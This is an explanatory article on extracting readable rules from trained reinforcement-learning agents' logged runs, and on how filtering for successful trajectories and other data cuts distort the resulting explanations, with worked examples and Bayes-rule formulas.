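# Explaining a trained agent from its successful runs: how (state, action) datasets are selected and what the selection hides

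## From an agent's runs to rules about its behaviour

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment such as a video game, a simulated road junction or a warehouse floor, and receives a numerical reward after each action. Over many attempts, it shifts towards the actions that bring in more reward. Most recent agents store what they have learned in a neural network, and an engineer who reads the network's weights learns almost nothing about when the agent will brake or turn left. Researchers commonly address this by running the trained agent, recording what it does in each situation, and fitting a short set of readable rules to the record. People then inspect the rules instead of the network. They can trust the rules only as far as the recorded situations allow, and a competent agent's record consists mostly of successes.

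### What a run consists of

A state is a complete description of the world at one moment, and an action is a move available to the agent. OpenAI's *Part 1*, an online introduction to the field, calls a partial description an "observation", though s often stands for both in the usual notation.

The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy always gives the same action in a given state. A stochastic policy gives each action a probability, π(a|s), of being taken in state s, and the agent samples an action from these probabilities at each step. A deterministic policy is the special case where one action in each state has probability 1.

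A trajectory is one complete run from start to end, a sequence of states, actions and rewards. Papers also use the words episode, rollout and trace for it. Its probability is a product:

P(trajectory) = ρ(s₀) × π(a₀|s₀) × P(s₁|s₀,a₀) × π(a₁|s₁) × P(s₂|s₁,a₁) × …

Here ρ(s₀) is the chance of starting in s₀, and P(s₁|s₀,a₀) is the chance that the environment moves to s₁ after action a₀ in s₀. The agent supplies only the π factors. The start and the environment's responses are partly luck, so the same policy produces both good and bad runs.

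The return is the sum of the rewards over one trajectory. Some authors discount it by multiplying the reward at step t by γ^t, with γ between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less. If the only reward is 1 for finishing the task, the undiscounted return is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and the expected return from a state is the probability of success from there. V(s) is that probability when the agent acts as usual from s onwards, and Q(s,a) is the probability when it first takes action a in s and then acts as usual.

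The visit distribution d(s) measures how often each state occurs when the agent runs. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) defines it as the distribution of states at each time step under the policy, averaged over the T steps of a run. This makes d(s) the chance of finding the agent in s at a random step of a random run. It depends on the agent as well as the environment, because different policies lead to different states. If an engineer pools the steps of runs that differ in length, a long run counts for more than a short one.

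### Fitting a readable model to the log

Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, separates policies that are readable by design from post-hoc explanations, which are produced after training and don't change the agent. One kind of post-hoc explanation is the surrogate, a readable model that imitates the opaque policy. *ORCAID* (2026), a recent surrogate method, aims for a small model whose actions stay close to the agent's.

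To extract rules from a trained agent, researchers run it for some number of trajectories, log the state and action at every time step, and fit a readable classifier to the log, with the state as input and the action as label. Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues applied this method to classic control problems in *Sample-based Rule Extraction for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. They stress that it needs no access to the network and no knowledge of the training algorithm, only a large enough set of recorded pairs.

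Before the classifier is trained, a feature map often translates the raw states in the log (pixels, say) into the simpler terms people want to read in the rules, such as "wall ahead". The rules can use only the features this map supplies. If it gives two states the same description, no classifier can distinguish them, even if the agent acts differently in each.

The form of the output depends on the classifier. A decision tree is a set of nested yes/no questions with an action at the end of each path. Of the 34 surrogate methods that Saulières lists, 17 use one. A rule learner returns IF-THEN statements, as in *Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning* (2021), where two rules sum up a gridworld policy of walking to the right border and then up to the goal. Inductive logic programming returns rules with variables that range over objects and distances.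 In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) obtained this rule from a warehouse agent: go forward if you carry nothing and a shelf due for delivery lies at most one cell to the north.

The natural score for a surrogate is fidelity, the share of states in which its action matches the agent's. A fidelity figure means little unless its author says how the states were weighted. The usual weighting is d(s), mostly because the logged states already follow that distribution.

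### A gridworld agent in 500 test environments

*Boolean Decision Rules for Reinforcement Learning Policy Summarisation* (McCarthy, Nair and colleagues, 2022) applies the whole method to an example small enough to follow in full. The agent moves on a five-by-five grid with empty cells, walls, lava and a goal. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and up to 0.9 more for taking a short path. Stepping into lava gives a reward of -1 and ends the trajectory. The policy is a neural network that takes an image of the whole grid as input.

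For the explanation, they replaced the image with a much less detailed description, a three-by-two block of cells in front of the agent, each marked as lava, wall, goal or empty. They trained the agent three times with different random seeds and ran each trained agent in 500 test environments, logging the features and action at every step. This gave 1,500 trajectories. The rule learner can separate only two classes at a time, so they fitted it twice, first to tell "forward" from "turn" and then, on the turning actions, to tell "left" from "right". Each fit yields a list of conditions (an OR of ANDs), any one of which is enough to predict the action.

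| Condition in front of the agent | Predicted action | Agreement with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Lava directly ahead | Turn | 0.99 |
| Wall directly ahead | Turn | 0.58 |
| Wall on the left | Turn right | 0.88 |
| Goal on the right | Turn right | 1.00 |
| Lava ahead, and lava ahead to the right | Turn right | 0.85 |
| Lava ahead, ahead to the right empty, left empty | Turn right | 0.69 |

The agent reached the goal in 97.0% of the 1,500 trajectories. In the other 45 or so, it walked into lava or got stuck until the step limit ran out. The dataset includes these failures along with the successes.

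Those few failures affect how to read the table, because moving forward into lava ends the trajectory, so every exception to the lava rule is the last entry of a failed run. The wall rule is stranger, since with a wall directly ahead the agent turned in only 58% of the recorded steps and otherwise pushed on into the wall. Stuck runs could account for much of this, because an agent that pushes against a wall until time runs out repeatedly adds the same (state, action) pair to the data, but McCarthy and colleagues do not break the figure down by run.

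They take the accuracy of the two fits, 80% for forward against turn and 84% for left against right, as a sign that the agent follows consistent rules. That seems generous for the first fit, because its F1 score, which combines the share of predicted turns that were real with the share of real turns that the rules predicted, is only 62%. Some of the shortfall must come from the feature map, because an agent that sees the whole grid can turn left or right depending on where the goal is, and the goal often lies outside the six cells. Some may come from pooling three separately trained networks, which may behave differently.

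McCarthy and colleagues want to use the rules for purposes such as debugging the agent and judging how it will behave in new environments. They concede that a global summary can miss the nuance of particular decisions, and suggest that careful sampling of trajectories might help. Predicting behaviour in new environments from a log is harder than debugging, because the log may not contain the states the agent will meet there.

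### Three ways for a state to be missing

A state can be absent, or nearly absent, from a dataset because the agent rarely visits it. If it appears in one trajectory in a thousand, a test of 500 independent trajectories has about a 61% chance (0.999^500) of missing it, and a test of 1,500 still has a 22% chance. Running more trajectories lowers this chance but takes more computation. Even if the state is recorded, a few pairs have little influence among thousands of others, and people who simplify the rules may drop it by hand. Engelhardt and colleagues did this with an agent that balances a pole on a cart. Their fitted tree had a branch that pushed the cart left when the pole leaned left while swinging quickly to the right. They ignored this branch when simplifying the tree because such states should "appear very seldom". The simplified rules push right in those states but still scored a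 perfect 200, so the disagreement between the two sets of rules isn't visible in the score.

Other states can be reached by some sequence of actions, but the agent's policy never produces such a sequence. For these states d(s) is exactly zero, so collecting more runs will not help. *ReShap* (2026), which fits trees and regressions to agents' runs, contains an extreme case. For one type of agent in the Atari games MsPacman and RoadRunner, the collected runs held fewer than two distinct actions. Logistic regression needs at least two classes, so the paper shows none for these agents. Any state that can only be reached by pressing a different button is missing from such runs, although a human player would get there within seconds. Finding out what the agent would do in such a state requires either placing it there or having query access, which is the ability to obtain the policy's action in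 any chosen state.

Finally, some states are unreachable, meaning that no sequence of actions from any start leads to them. The gridworld has a single goal, but its feature map can describe a view with two. A decision tree fitted to the log assigns an action to that view too, because every input ends in some leaf. This is harmless while the environment stays the same, but a change such as adding a second goal can make unreachable states reachable.

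A state can be missing from the log because it is rare, because the agent never enters it, or because it cannot occur. The log does not record which reason applies, so telling these cases apart requires a longer run, a simulator or knowledge of the environment.

### A delivery robot at a fork

A toy case makes the effect of the dataset easy to calculate. A delivery robot meets one fork per trajectory. The floor is dry in 90% of trajectories and wet in 10%. The agent is deterministic. On a dry floor it takes the short route, and 98% of those trajectories end in a successful delivery. On a wet floor it takes the detour, and only 20% do. The true policy is therefore two rules:

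- IF the floor is dry THEN take the short route.
- IF the floor is wet THEN take the detour.

Overall success is 0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.902, or 90.2%. In the notation above, V(dry) = 0.98 and V(wet) = 0.20. Because the agent has only one action in each state, these are also Q(dry, short route) and Q(wet, detour).

The robot never takes the short route on a wet floor, so we cannot use its log to estimate Q(wet, short route) or to tell whether the detour is a poor choice or the better of two bad ones. The robot rarely reaches the fork when the floor is wet, and it never visits the wet stretch of the short route beyond the fork, although that state is reachable.

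Suppose the robot runs 1,000 times and we log the (state, action) pair at each fork. The log holds about 900 pairs of dry floor and short route, and about 100 pairs of wet floor and detour. A decision tree that tests only whether the floor is wet reproduces the policy exactly. A simpler surrogate that always predicts "short route" has a fidelity of 90% under the visit distribution and 50% if dry and wet floors count equally. But with 100 counterexamples in the log, hardly any learning algorithm would produce it.

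This assumes that the log includes every trajectory, even the failures, but some pipelines discard some trajectories first. In *Learning Symbolic Persistent Macro-Actions for POMDP Solving Over Time*, Veronese, Meli and Farinelli (2025) learn rules only from a planning program's runs with above-average discounted return. Suppose the robot's engineer similarly keeps only the trajectories that ended in a delivery. What would an explainer with only the state-action pairs from those trajectories conclude about wet floors?

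## How high-return trajectories are chosen

The explanation of a trained agent depends partly on how the engineer picks the trajectories. If the agent is a delivery robot, the choice is easy because each trajectory either ends in a delivery or doesn't. But most tasks produce a range of returns, so the engineer has to choose the minimum return a trajectory needs to stay in the dataset.

### Thresholds, averages, ranks and weights

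Suppose an agent has finished ten trajectories, with returns of −40, 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 and 11. The table lists five ways an engineer could favour the ones with higher returns.

| Rule | What the engineer must choose | What drops out | Kept from the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | The lowest acceptable return, or a definition of success | Every trajectory below it | 4, if the threshold is 8 |
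| Above average | Which trajectories to average over | Every trajectory at or below the mean | 8 |
| Top k per cent | k | All the others, however good they are | 2, if k is 20 |
| Single best run | How to break ties | Everything else | 1 |
| Weighting by return | A function that turns returns into weights | Nothing outright, but poor runs count for little | 10, with unequal weights |

A fixed threshold applies the same standard to every agent, but it can keep all of an agent's data or none of it. Choosing one also requires some knowledge of the scoring. In LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft has to land softly between two flags. *Know your Trajectory* (Clifford, Jay and colleagues, 2025) lists a group of five LunarLander trajectories with an average reward of 116.87. All five lasted for the maximum of 1,000 steps, which the paper takes as a sign of failed or meandering attempts. A threshold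 of 100 would count at least one of them as a success.

The above-average rule may need tuning because very bad runs lower the mean and can let mediocre runs into the dataset. In the example, a single run with a return of −40 lowers the mean to 2.2, so eight trajectories pass. If that run had scored 1, the mean would have been 6.3 and only five would have passed. When the return is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the rule keeps exactly the successes as long as the runs include both outcomes, because the mean then lies between 0 and 1. If every run earns the same return, no run is above average and the dataset is empty.

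Keeping a fixed percentage of runs, ranked by return, sets the amount of data but lets its quality vary. If an agent succeeds in only 5% of its runs, the top 20% consists mostly of failures. If it always succeeds, the same cut discards four successes out of five, perhaps because they took a few steps longer. Keeping only the best run is the extreme case. It leaves very little data, and the more random the environment, the more that run's return depends on luck.

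Weighting keeps every record but makes some count for more when the surrogate is fitted. Returns can be negative, so they can't always be used directly as weights. One solution is to give a trajectory with return R the weight exp(R/β), where the engineer picks a positive number β. With β = 5, the run that scored 4 counts for about a quarter as much as the run that scored 11, and the run at −40 counts for almost nothing. A very large β gives all runs nearly equal weight, and a very small one comes close to keeping only the best.

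All five rules also depend on the discount factor γ. If γ is 0.95, a reward of 1,000 at step 85 adds only about 13 to the return. A run that succeeds slowly can then rank below one that collects a few small rewards early and fails.

### From a planner's traces to logic examples

Veronese and colleagues describe their selection unusually clearly in their paper on macro-actions, which are short sequences of actions that a planner can try as a unit. They want rules that speed up a planner, so they have a practical reason to prefer good runs. Their agent is POMCP, a planning program with no trained network. Before each move, it simulates many possible futures and compares the average returns of its options. It has no access to the full state, so it maintains a belief, which is a probability for each possible state, and the records are pairs of a belief and an action.

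One of the two test tasks is rocksample, in which an agent moves on a 12-by-12 grid with four rocks, each either valuable or worthless. Sampling a valuable rock gives a reward of 10, sampling a worthless one gives -10, and leaving the grid on the right gives 10. The agent knows where the rocks are but not which are valuable. It can use a step to check a rock from a distance, but the check is less accurate the further away the rock is. The recorded runs come from POMCP with 32,768 simulations.

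From these runs they kept those with an above-average discounted return. Their method section sounds stricter, describing "the traces in which the agent obtained the highest return", but the experiments use the average. Within each remaining run, they then kept only stretches in which the agent took the same action at least twice in a row, because they wanted rules for actions that persist over time.

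Each retained step becomes an example for a logic learner called ILASP. If an agent moves east twice towards a rock two cells to its right, the first step gives an example whose context lists the features of the situation, such as the distance of 2. The example includes the statement "start going east" and excludes the equivalent statement for every other action, such as "start going north". The second example has a distance of 1, includes "continue going east" and again excludes the alternatives. ILASP searches for the shortest set of rules that imply the included statements but not the excluded ones. It can leave some examples unexplained, and it outputs their number. One resulting rule starts a move east when a rock lies to the east, is no further north than the agent, and is more than 70% likely to be valuable.

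The excluded statements treat the moves the planner did not choose as wrong. This is a strong assumption, because a planner may have two equally good moves and pick one more or less at random. If a second run picks the other move in a situation with the same features, the two examples conflict and ILASP will usually have to leave one unexplained. The discarded runs supply neither included nor excluded statements, so if the agent made a mistake in one of them, the learner receives no example of it and no sign that anything went wrong.

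Above-average runs in rocksample do not necessarily contain better decisions, because the values of the rocks are random. Before discounting, the best possible return is 10 (for leaving the grid) on a map with four worthless rocks and 50 on a map with four valuable ones. If the average is taken over all maps, as the description suggests, the filter will tend to favour maps with more valuable rocks and will exclude even a perfectly played run on a map with few. Discounting also favours rocks that are close by. To select for skill, an engineer could compare each run with other runs on the same map.

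The second cut removed entire actions. Checking and sampling rarely occur several times in a row, so the method produced rules only for the four directions of movement, and Veronese and colleagues took the rules for checking and sampling from earlier work. The movement rules cover 83% to 99% of their examples, but those examples come only from the retained stretches, so the figures don't measure how well the rules fit the planner's behaviour as a whole.

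The paper doesn't report how many runs passed the filter. Veronese and colleagues say their method needs 1,000 traces, compared with 20,000 training episodes for a neural network, but they don't specify whether they counted the traces before or after filtering. They also don't compare their rules with rules learned from all the traces. In their second task, a Pac-Man variant called pocman, the learned rules permit moves in directions where the chance of a ghost is as high as 80%, provided that food is reasonably likely. POMCP may really take risks that large, or the runs in which such moves ended badly may have had below-average returns and been filtered out.

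The work that they extend, *Learning Logic Specifications for Soft Policy Guidance in POMCP* (Mazzi, Meli and colleagues, 2023), assumes "good" traces, in which a near-optimal policy completes the task with a high discounted return. It suggests obtaining them by, for instance, tuning POMCP, and adds counterexamples for the actions that the planner did not take. Unlike the above-average rule, which discards runs afterwards, tuning improves the agent before it runs. A tuned planner still has unlucky runs, which stay in the dataset unless somebody removes them.

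Meli, Castellini and Farinelli (2024), in *Learning Logic Specifications for Policy Guidance in POMDPs*, put less weight on the quality of the planner. They run POMCP without expert hints in small scenarios to generate fewer than 1,000 traces, and argue that useful rules can come from a planner that doesn't know the best strategy. Restricting the runs to small scenarios also selects the data. Veronese and colleagues trained with two ghosts in pocman and tested with up to four, so no training run included three or four ghosts, whatever its return.

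### Logging every run

*Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, 2025) describes no selection by return. Its method, LEGIBLE, is for finding weaknesses in trained agents. The researchers ran each agent for 600 episodes in Pac-Man levels and simulated road traffic, and put all the observed (state, action) pairs into a single multiset, in which a pair that occurs fifty times is kept fifty times.

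Tappler and colleagues then applied RIPPER, a standard algorithm for learning IF-THEN rules, to one action at a time. To learn when the agent goes north, they gave RIPPER the records in which it went north as positive examples and all the others as negative ones. They also learned rules about what the agent avoids. For avoiding north, the positive examples were states in which the agent's Q-function (here its estimate of future reward) ranked north lowest, and the negative examples were states in which the agent went north. One such rule was that the agent avoids going north when there is a wall to the north.

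LEGIBLE's avoided actions are a better basis for a claim about avoidance than the excluded actions in ILASP's examples. An action that scored just below the best one still counts as excluded for ILASP, but LEGIBLE treats it as avoided only if it also ranked last. To identify avoided actions, the engineer needs the agent's Q-function as well as its log.

LEGIBLE's logs probably contain many failures. When Tappler and colleagues evaluated the agents without rules in the small Pac-Man level without capsules, they averaged 450.6 points. An agent earns 10 points per pellet and another 500 for completing the level, and loses 500 for running into a ghost, so one that nearly always completed the level should have scored higher. Logs consist mostly of successes only if the agent is competent, and many agents in research papers are only moderately good.

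*ReShap* also uses complete runs, unlike an earlier version of the method presented in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*. For that version, Qian, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) recorded 1,000 episodes but fitted their readable models to a handful of points. They calculated how much each feature contributed to the agent's choice in each state, and grouped the results into as many clusters as there were actions. They then located a point on the boundary between each pair of clusters, translated it back into a state and queried the agent for its action there. MsPacman has nine actions and therefore 36 pairs of clusters, so each readable model for that game was fitted to 36 examples.

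This selection does not use return. It favours states near the border between two actions, a sensible place to look for the agent's decision rule, but 36 points leave out nearly everything the agent does in ordinary play. Two of the same researchers abandoned the idea in *ReShap*, which trains on every state in the 1,000 episodes rather than on "a small set of specially selected states", giving 173,506 pairs for one MsPacman agent.

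These five papers are too few to show how common filtering is. Veronese and colleagues filter trajectories by return, Mazzi and colleagues assume the traces are good, and McCarthy and colleagues, LEGIBLE and ReShap use complete runs. When researchers write only that they "collected trajectories" from an agent, readers can't tell whether any were discarded.

### Training selects too

Those 173,506 pairs come from the MsPacman agent that always presses the same button. ReShap's tree for this agent is a single leaf, which matches the agent's actions perfectly. Nobody filtered the data, because the agent had already learned to press only that button during training.

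Most agents end up with a more varied policy, but training narrows their data in a similar way. The delivery robot may have tried the short route on a wet floor hundreds of times during training, slid, received no reward and gradually stopped taking it. By the time the engineer starts recording, that behaviour has disappeared. This is implicit selection, whereas a success filter selects explicitly.

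An explicit filter would remove about 98 of the robot's 1,000 recorded trajectories, and the engineer could count, inspect and restore them. Implicit selection prevents some trajectories from being recorded at all, so nobody can restore them, although data kept from the agent's training may still show the abandoned behaviour.

Training and filtering also treat luck differently. Training depends on how well an action tends to turn out over many attempts, while a filter selects each trajectory by how it ended. The filter can therefore keep a state and action from one run and discard the identical pair from another because the robot slipped later. With enough visits, an unfiltered log gives the right frequency of each action in every state it contains, even if it contains few states.

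Clifford and colleagues ran into implicit selection when they tried to rank trajectories by importance. They found that most trajectories from a fully trained, optimal agent are "nearly identical in quality", which gave them little basis for ranking. They therefore used trajectories from the whole course of training, including the early failures. This restores variety, but the early runs come from earlier versions of the policy, so a rule fitted to the mixture could describe a mistake that the finished agent no longer makes.

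### Cuts after the logging

Engineers often clean a dataset before fitting anything to it, and ordinary cleaning, such as removing duplicates, can change the data as much as a success filter. Without duplicates, the robot's log shrinks to one pair for the dry floor and one for the wet floor, so wet floors go from 10% of the data to 50%. This represents rare states better, but it erases how often a stochastic policy takes each action. After duplicates are removed, an agent that turned left 99 times and right once in the same state appears to have no preference.

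The effect of removing duplicates also depends on the feature map. Two states described by precise positions and speeds are almost never identical, so there may be no duplicates until the engineer translates the states into simpler features. In the gridworld of McCarthy and colleagues, where the features describe only six cells, removing duplicates would reduce a long series of pushes against the same wall to one record.

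Balancing the actions is another common step in training classifiers. The engineer might keep all 100 detours and draw 100 of the 900 short routes, so that the surrogate cannot score well by always predicting the more frequent action. If a success filter is applied first, balancing can raise the share of an action that rarely appears in the remaining runs, but it can't bring back one that occurred only in failed runs.

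Rules can also be filtered after they are learned. Tappler and colleagues discard every rule with an accuracy below 0.9 or a coverage (the share of records to which the rule applies) below 0.01. Suppose the delivery robot meets ice in one trajectory out of 200 and always stops. The rule "IF there is ice THEN stop" would have an accuracy of 1 but a coverage of 0.005, so it would be discarded even though the engineer had logged every run.

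### Choosing what people see

For readability, *ReShap* prints its decision trees with only three levels of questions, but the fidelity and return figures are for the full trees, which readers don't see. A branch for an unusual situation could easily lie below the third level, and then the printed tree gives a different action from the full tree.

Clifford and colleagues explain an agent through a single trajectory. In each state, they use the agent's Q-values to measure the gap between the best and the worst action, reasoning that a choice matters more where a mistake would do more harm. They multiply this gap by a term that grows as the agent approaches its goal, then average the product over the trajectory. From the k trajectories with the highest averages, they pick the one with the best outcome, such as the highest reward or the fewest steps.

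This method ranks trajectories by importance, but it works much like a filter on return. Clifford and colleagues tried several versions of the goal term and preferred the one whose top five trajectories had the best results. In LunarLander, those five averaged a reward of 207.13, compared with 116.87 when trajectories were ranked only by the gap between actions. They consider this a success because they want to find optimal behaviour, but it is a drawback for someone who wants to know how the agent usually behaves.

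To explain the chosen trajectory, they return to each state along it, force the agent to take a different action, and then let it continue as usual. In Acrobot, where a two-part arm has to swing up to a target height, every alternative took longer than the original, so they conclude that the agent's path was better.

Part of that advantage could come from the selection. The best of many runs is likely to have had some luck, so a fresh attempt from partway through it will usually do worse than the original run, even if the new action is just as good. A fair test would also restart the agent from the same states with its original action and compare the two sets of fresh attempts.

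When Clifford and colleagues ranked trajectories by the gap alone, some of the alternatives beat the top-ranked trajectory. They count this against the simpler ranking, because its top trajectory wasn't optimal. An engineer looking for faults might prefer that trajectory, since it contains states where the agent had a better action available and didn't take it.

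## What selection does to the recorded states and actions

A success filter selects trajectories only by how they ended, but this changes how often each state and each action appears in the data. If every trajectory ends in a clear success or failure, Bayes' rule gives the size of both changes.

### Two formulas from Bayes' rule

Suppose that all trajectories have the same length and that one fixed policy produced them. Pick a random step from the unfiltered log. The chance that it shows state s and action a, and also belongs to a successful trajectory, is a product of three probabilities:

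P(s, a, success) = d(s) × π(a|s) × Q(s,a)

The agent has to be in s, it has to choose a there, and the rest of the trajectory has to go well. The retained data contain only steps from successful trajectories, so we divide by the chance that a random step belongs to one. With equal lengths, this is the overall success rate:

P(s, a | success) = d(s) × π(a|s) × Q(s,a) / P(success)

Adding this up over all actions gives the share of the retained data that shows state s. The average of Q(s,a) over the agent's own choices is V(s), so:

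P(s | success) = d(s) × V(s) / P(success)

Dividing the joint formula by this one leaves the action frequencies within a state:

P(a | s, success) = π(a|s) × Q(s,a) / V(s)

Selecting successful runs increases a state's share of the records if the agent succeeds more often from that state than it does overall. Within a state, it increases an action's share if that action leads to success more often than the agent's average choice there.

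Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves both formulas, stating the one for states in terms of visits per trajectory. Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022) had already found a version of the action formula in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, and Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) derive it in an appendix to *Beyond the Teacher*, a paper on training small language models. All three papers are about improving agents rather than explaining them. In what Russo calls success conditioning, an engineer collects an agent's runs, keeps the successful ones and trains a new policy to imitate them. Fitting a decision tree to successful runs is the same procedure with a more readable model, so the same mathematics applies.

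Bayes' rule needs few assumptions, but treating Q(s,a) as a fact about the state and action alone also requires that the chance of success not depend on how the agent got to s. A step limit breaks this condition, because a robot ten cells from its goal has a good chance with ninety steps left and no chance with five. Pooling several agents, as McCarthy and colleagues did with their three trained networks, also breaks it, because the chance of success then depends on which network is acting. Russo solves this by including the history in the state. Without this, the formulas still hold for averages over the log, but Q(s,a) averages over all the circumstances in which the agent took a in s.

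The action formula also requires V(s) to be above zero. If the agent never succeeds from s, the retained data don't include that state, so there are no action frequencies to calculate. Russo assumes that success is possible from every state in which the run is still going. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, suggest removing states with no chance of success and treating entry into one as the end of the run. Both approaches are reasonable for improving a policy but less helpful for explaining an agent, because people may particularly want to know what it does when it is bound to fail.

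### Difficult states lose most of their records

The delivery robot meets one fork per trajectory, so its log satisfies the equal-length assumption. In 1,000 runs we would expect these numbers:

| Floor | Recorded action | Pairs logged | Pairs kept | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | Short route | 900 | 882 | 90% | 97.8% |
| Wet | Detour | 100 | 20 | 10% | 2.2% |

The formula gives the same result for the wet floor: 0.10 × 0.20 / 0.902 ≈ 2.2%. Selection removes one in fifty of the dry-floor records and four in five of the wet-floor records.

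These are averages, and chance matters more when there are fewer runs. In 1,000 runs, usually between about 11 and 29 wet-floor pairs will pass the filter. In 100 runs, we would expect two, with a 13% chance (0.98^100) of getting none. Without the filter, the chance that 100 runs include no wet floor is less than 1 in 30,000.

The filter can reduce a state's share of the dataset to zero, but it can't increase a share by more than a factor of 1/P(success), because V(s) is at most 1. For the robot, that factor is 1.11. When an agent is competent, the filter barely changes the shares of common states but can remove rare ones. The total share that moves between states also can't exceed the failure rate. For the robot, the failure rate is 9.8%, and 7.8 percentage points move from wet to dry. A statistic averaged over the whole dataset may therefore hardly change, even if the filter has removed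 nearly every record of some situation.

Where a state falls within a run also matters. If every trajectory starts in the same state, V at that state equals P(success), so its share doesn't change. States on a smooth path to the goal gain a little share, and states reached after something has gone wrong lose share. Suppose a simulated spacecraft lands safely in 95% of runs, but only 5% of the time once it has tipped over near the ground. The tipped-over states fall to about a nineteenth of their previous share (0.05/0.95). The agent may consistently try to recover in the same way, but nearly all the examples of this are in the discarded runs.

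### Long runs and short runs

When trajectories differ in length, the share of runs that succeed no longer equals the share of steps that belong to successful runs.

Russo's version of the state formula avoids this problem by counting visits. The average number of visits to s in a successful trajectory is V(s)/P(success) times the average in all trajectories, whatever their lengths. To get from visits to shares of the pooled data, we divide by the average length, which may differ between successful runs and all runs:

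share after = share before × V(s)/P(success) × (average length of all runs / average length of successful runs)

The extra factor is the same for every state, so how two states compare still depends only on d(s) × V(s). But the factor does change how much of the data the filter removes, and whether it removes more or less depends on the task.

In CartPole, the pole-balancing task used by Engelhardt and colleagues, the agent receives a reward of 1 for every step the pole stays up, so a run's return equals its length. Suppose an agent lasts the full 200 steps in half of its runs and drops the pole after 50 steps in the other half. In 100 runs, the successes contribute 10,000 (state, action) pairs and the failures 2,500. The failures make up half of the runs but only 20% of the pairs, so they are underrepresented even before filtering. Keeping only the successful runs then removes that 20%,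 including every record of the pole falling.

In MountainCar, failed runs are longer than successful ones. A car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth in a valley until it is fast enough to climb out, and it loses one point per step, so the best runs are the shortest. Suppose 90 out of 100 runs reach the flag after 110 steps and the other ten continue until the limit of 200. The failures are 10% of the runs but about 17% of the (state, action) pairs (2,000 of 11,900). Filtering them out therefore removes a larger share of the data than the success rate suggests.

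A stricter return threshold also favours longer runs in CartPole but shorter ones in MountainCar. The longer CartPole runs contribute more pairs each, most of which show a nearly upright pole. In the shorter MountainCar runs, the car needed few swings, which depends partly on where it started. The threshold may exclude runs with an extra swing, along with the states from that swing, even though the car reached the flag.

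Readers therefore can't use the agent's success rate alone to work out how much data a filter removed. They also need to know how many (state, action) pairs came from the discarded runs.

### When the most frequent action changes

The filter can remove every record of a state, but it cannot misrepresent what a deterministic agent does in the states that remain. The agent takes only one action in each state, so Q(s,a) equals V(s) and the formula multiplies that action's frequency by 1. For example, all 20 of the robot's remaining wet-floor pairs show the detour.

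A stochastic agent has no such protection. Suppose an agent takes action a with probability 0.6 and then succeeds 40% of the time, and takes action b with probability 0.4 and then succeeds 90% of the time. The chance of success from this state is V(s) = 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.60. In the retained data:

- Action a appears in 0.24/0.60 = 40% of the records.
- Action b appears in 0.36/0.60 = 60% of the records.

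A surrogate that predicts the most frequent action would predict b, although the agent prefers a. Collecting more successful runs would not correct this. As Russo notes, a model that minimises its prediction error on successful trajectories learns the filtered frequencies, so even a perfect learner with unlimited retained data would assign b a probability of 60%.

The filter multiplies the ratio between two action frequencies by the ratio between their success rates. In the example, the agent favours a by 1.5 to 1, but b succeeds 2.25 times as often, so b appears more often in the retained records. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) gives an extreme case. An agent takes one action with a small probability ε, and that action succeeds with probability 1 − ε. Otherwise the agent takes the other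 action, which succeeds with probability ε. Each action then accounts for half of the successes. If ε is 0.01, an action that the agent takes once in a hundred visits makes up half of the retained records.

That agent fails about 98% of the time, and a reversal this large is possible only when failure is common. Q(s,a) can't exceed 1, so selection can increase an action's frequency by at most a factor of 1/V(s). An action that the agent takes 10% of the time can become the majority only if the agent fails from that state more than 80% of the time. Where the agent nearly always succeeds, only actions that were already close to 50% can become the majority. The retained labels of a stochastic agent are therefore least reliable in the states from which it fails most often, and these states also lose the most records.

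Filtering also tends to distort the agent's recorded choices more when those choices have a larger effect on success. Russo measures this effect with action-influence, which is the variance of Q(s,a) over the agent's own choices, divided by V(s)². In the example with a and b, it is 0.06/0.36, or about 0.17. It is zero when the agent is deterministic or every action is equally likely to succeed. In one of Russo's examples, an agent chooses equally often between actions with success rates of 0.495 and 0.505, and filtering changes their frequencies by only half a percentage point.

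Zhong and colleagues also require π(a|s) to be the policy that produced the runs, including any random sampling and any restriction on the available actions. Many agents make random exploratory moves during training. If an engineer leaves exploration on while recording, an agent that would otherwise always take its best-rated action sometimes acts at random in the recorded runs. The filter then keeps more of the random moves that happened to work than of those that caused a failure, so some of the noise can look like good judgement.

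### A deterministic agent with merged states

Selecting successful runs can shift even a deterministic agent's labels when a feature map merges several states. Suppose a driving agent meets two states equally often, and the feature map describes both as "car close". In the first state the agent brakes and succeeds 90% of the time. In the second it accelerates and succeeds 30% of the time. The agent brakes in half of the "car close" records in the unfiltered log, but in 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15) = 75% of those in the retained data.

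For any description f, the general formula adds up the states that share it:

P(a | f, success) = Σ d(s) π(a|s) Q(s,a) / Σ d(s) V(s)

This is the earlier action formula with averages over the merged states. The agent now seems to choose at random between braking and accelerating, although details missing from the features determined its action every time.

The success rates are also harder to interpret than in the example with a and b. Accelerating may have been the right action in the second state, perhaps because a lorry was approaching from behind and braking would have failed even more often. In that case, the success rate was only 30% because the situation was dangerous, not because the agent chose badly. Someone who sees only the retained data would think the agent is more cautious than it is.

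Filtering can also make a rule appear more accurate. The rule "IF a car is close THEN brake" agrees with 50% of the unfiltered records and 75% of the retained ones, although the agent is the same in both cases.

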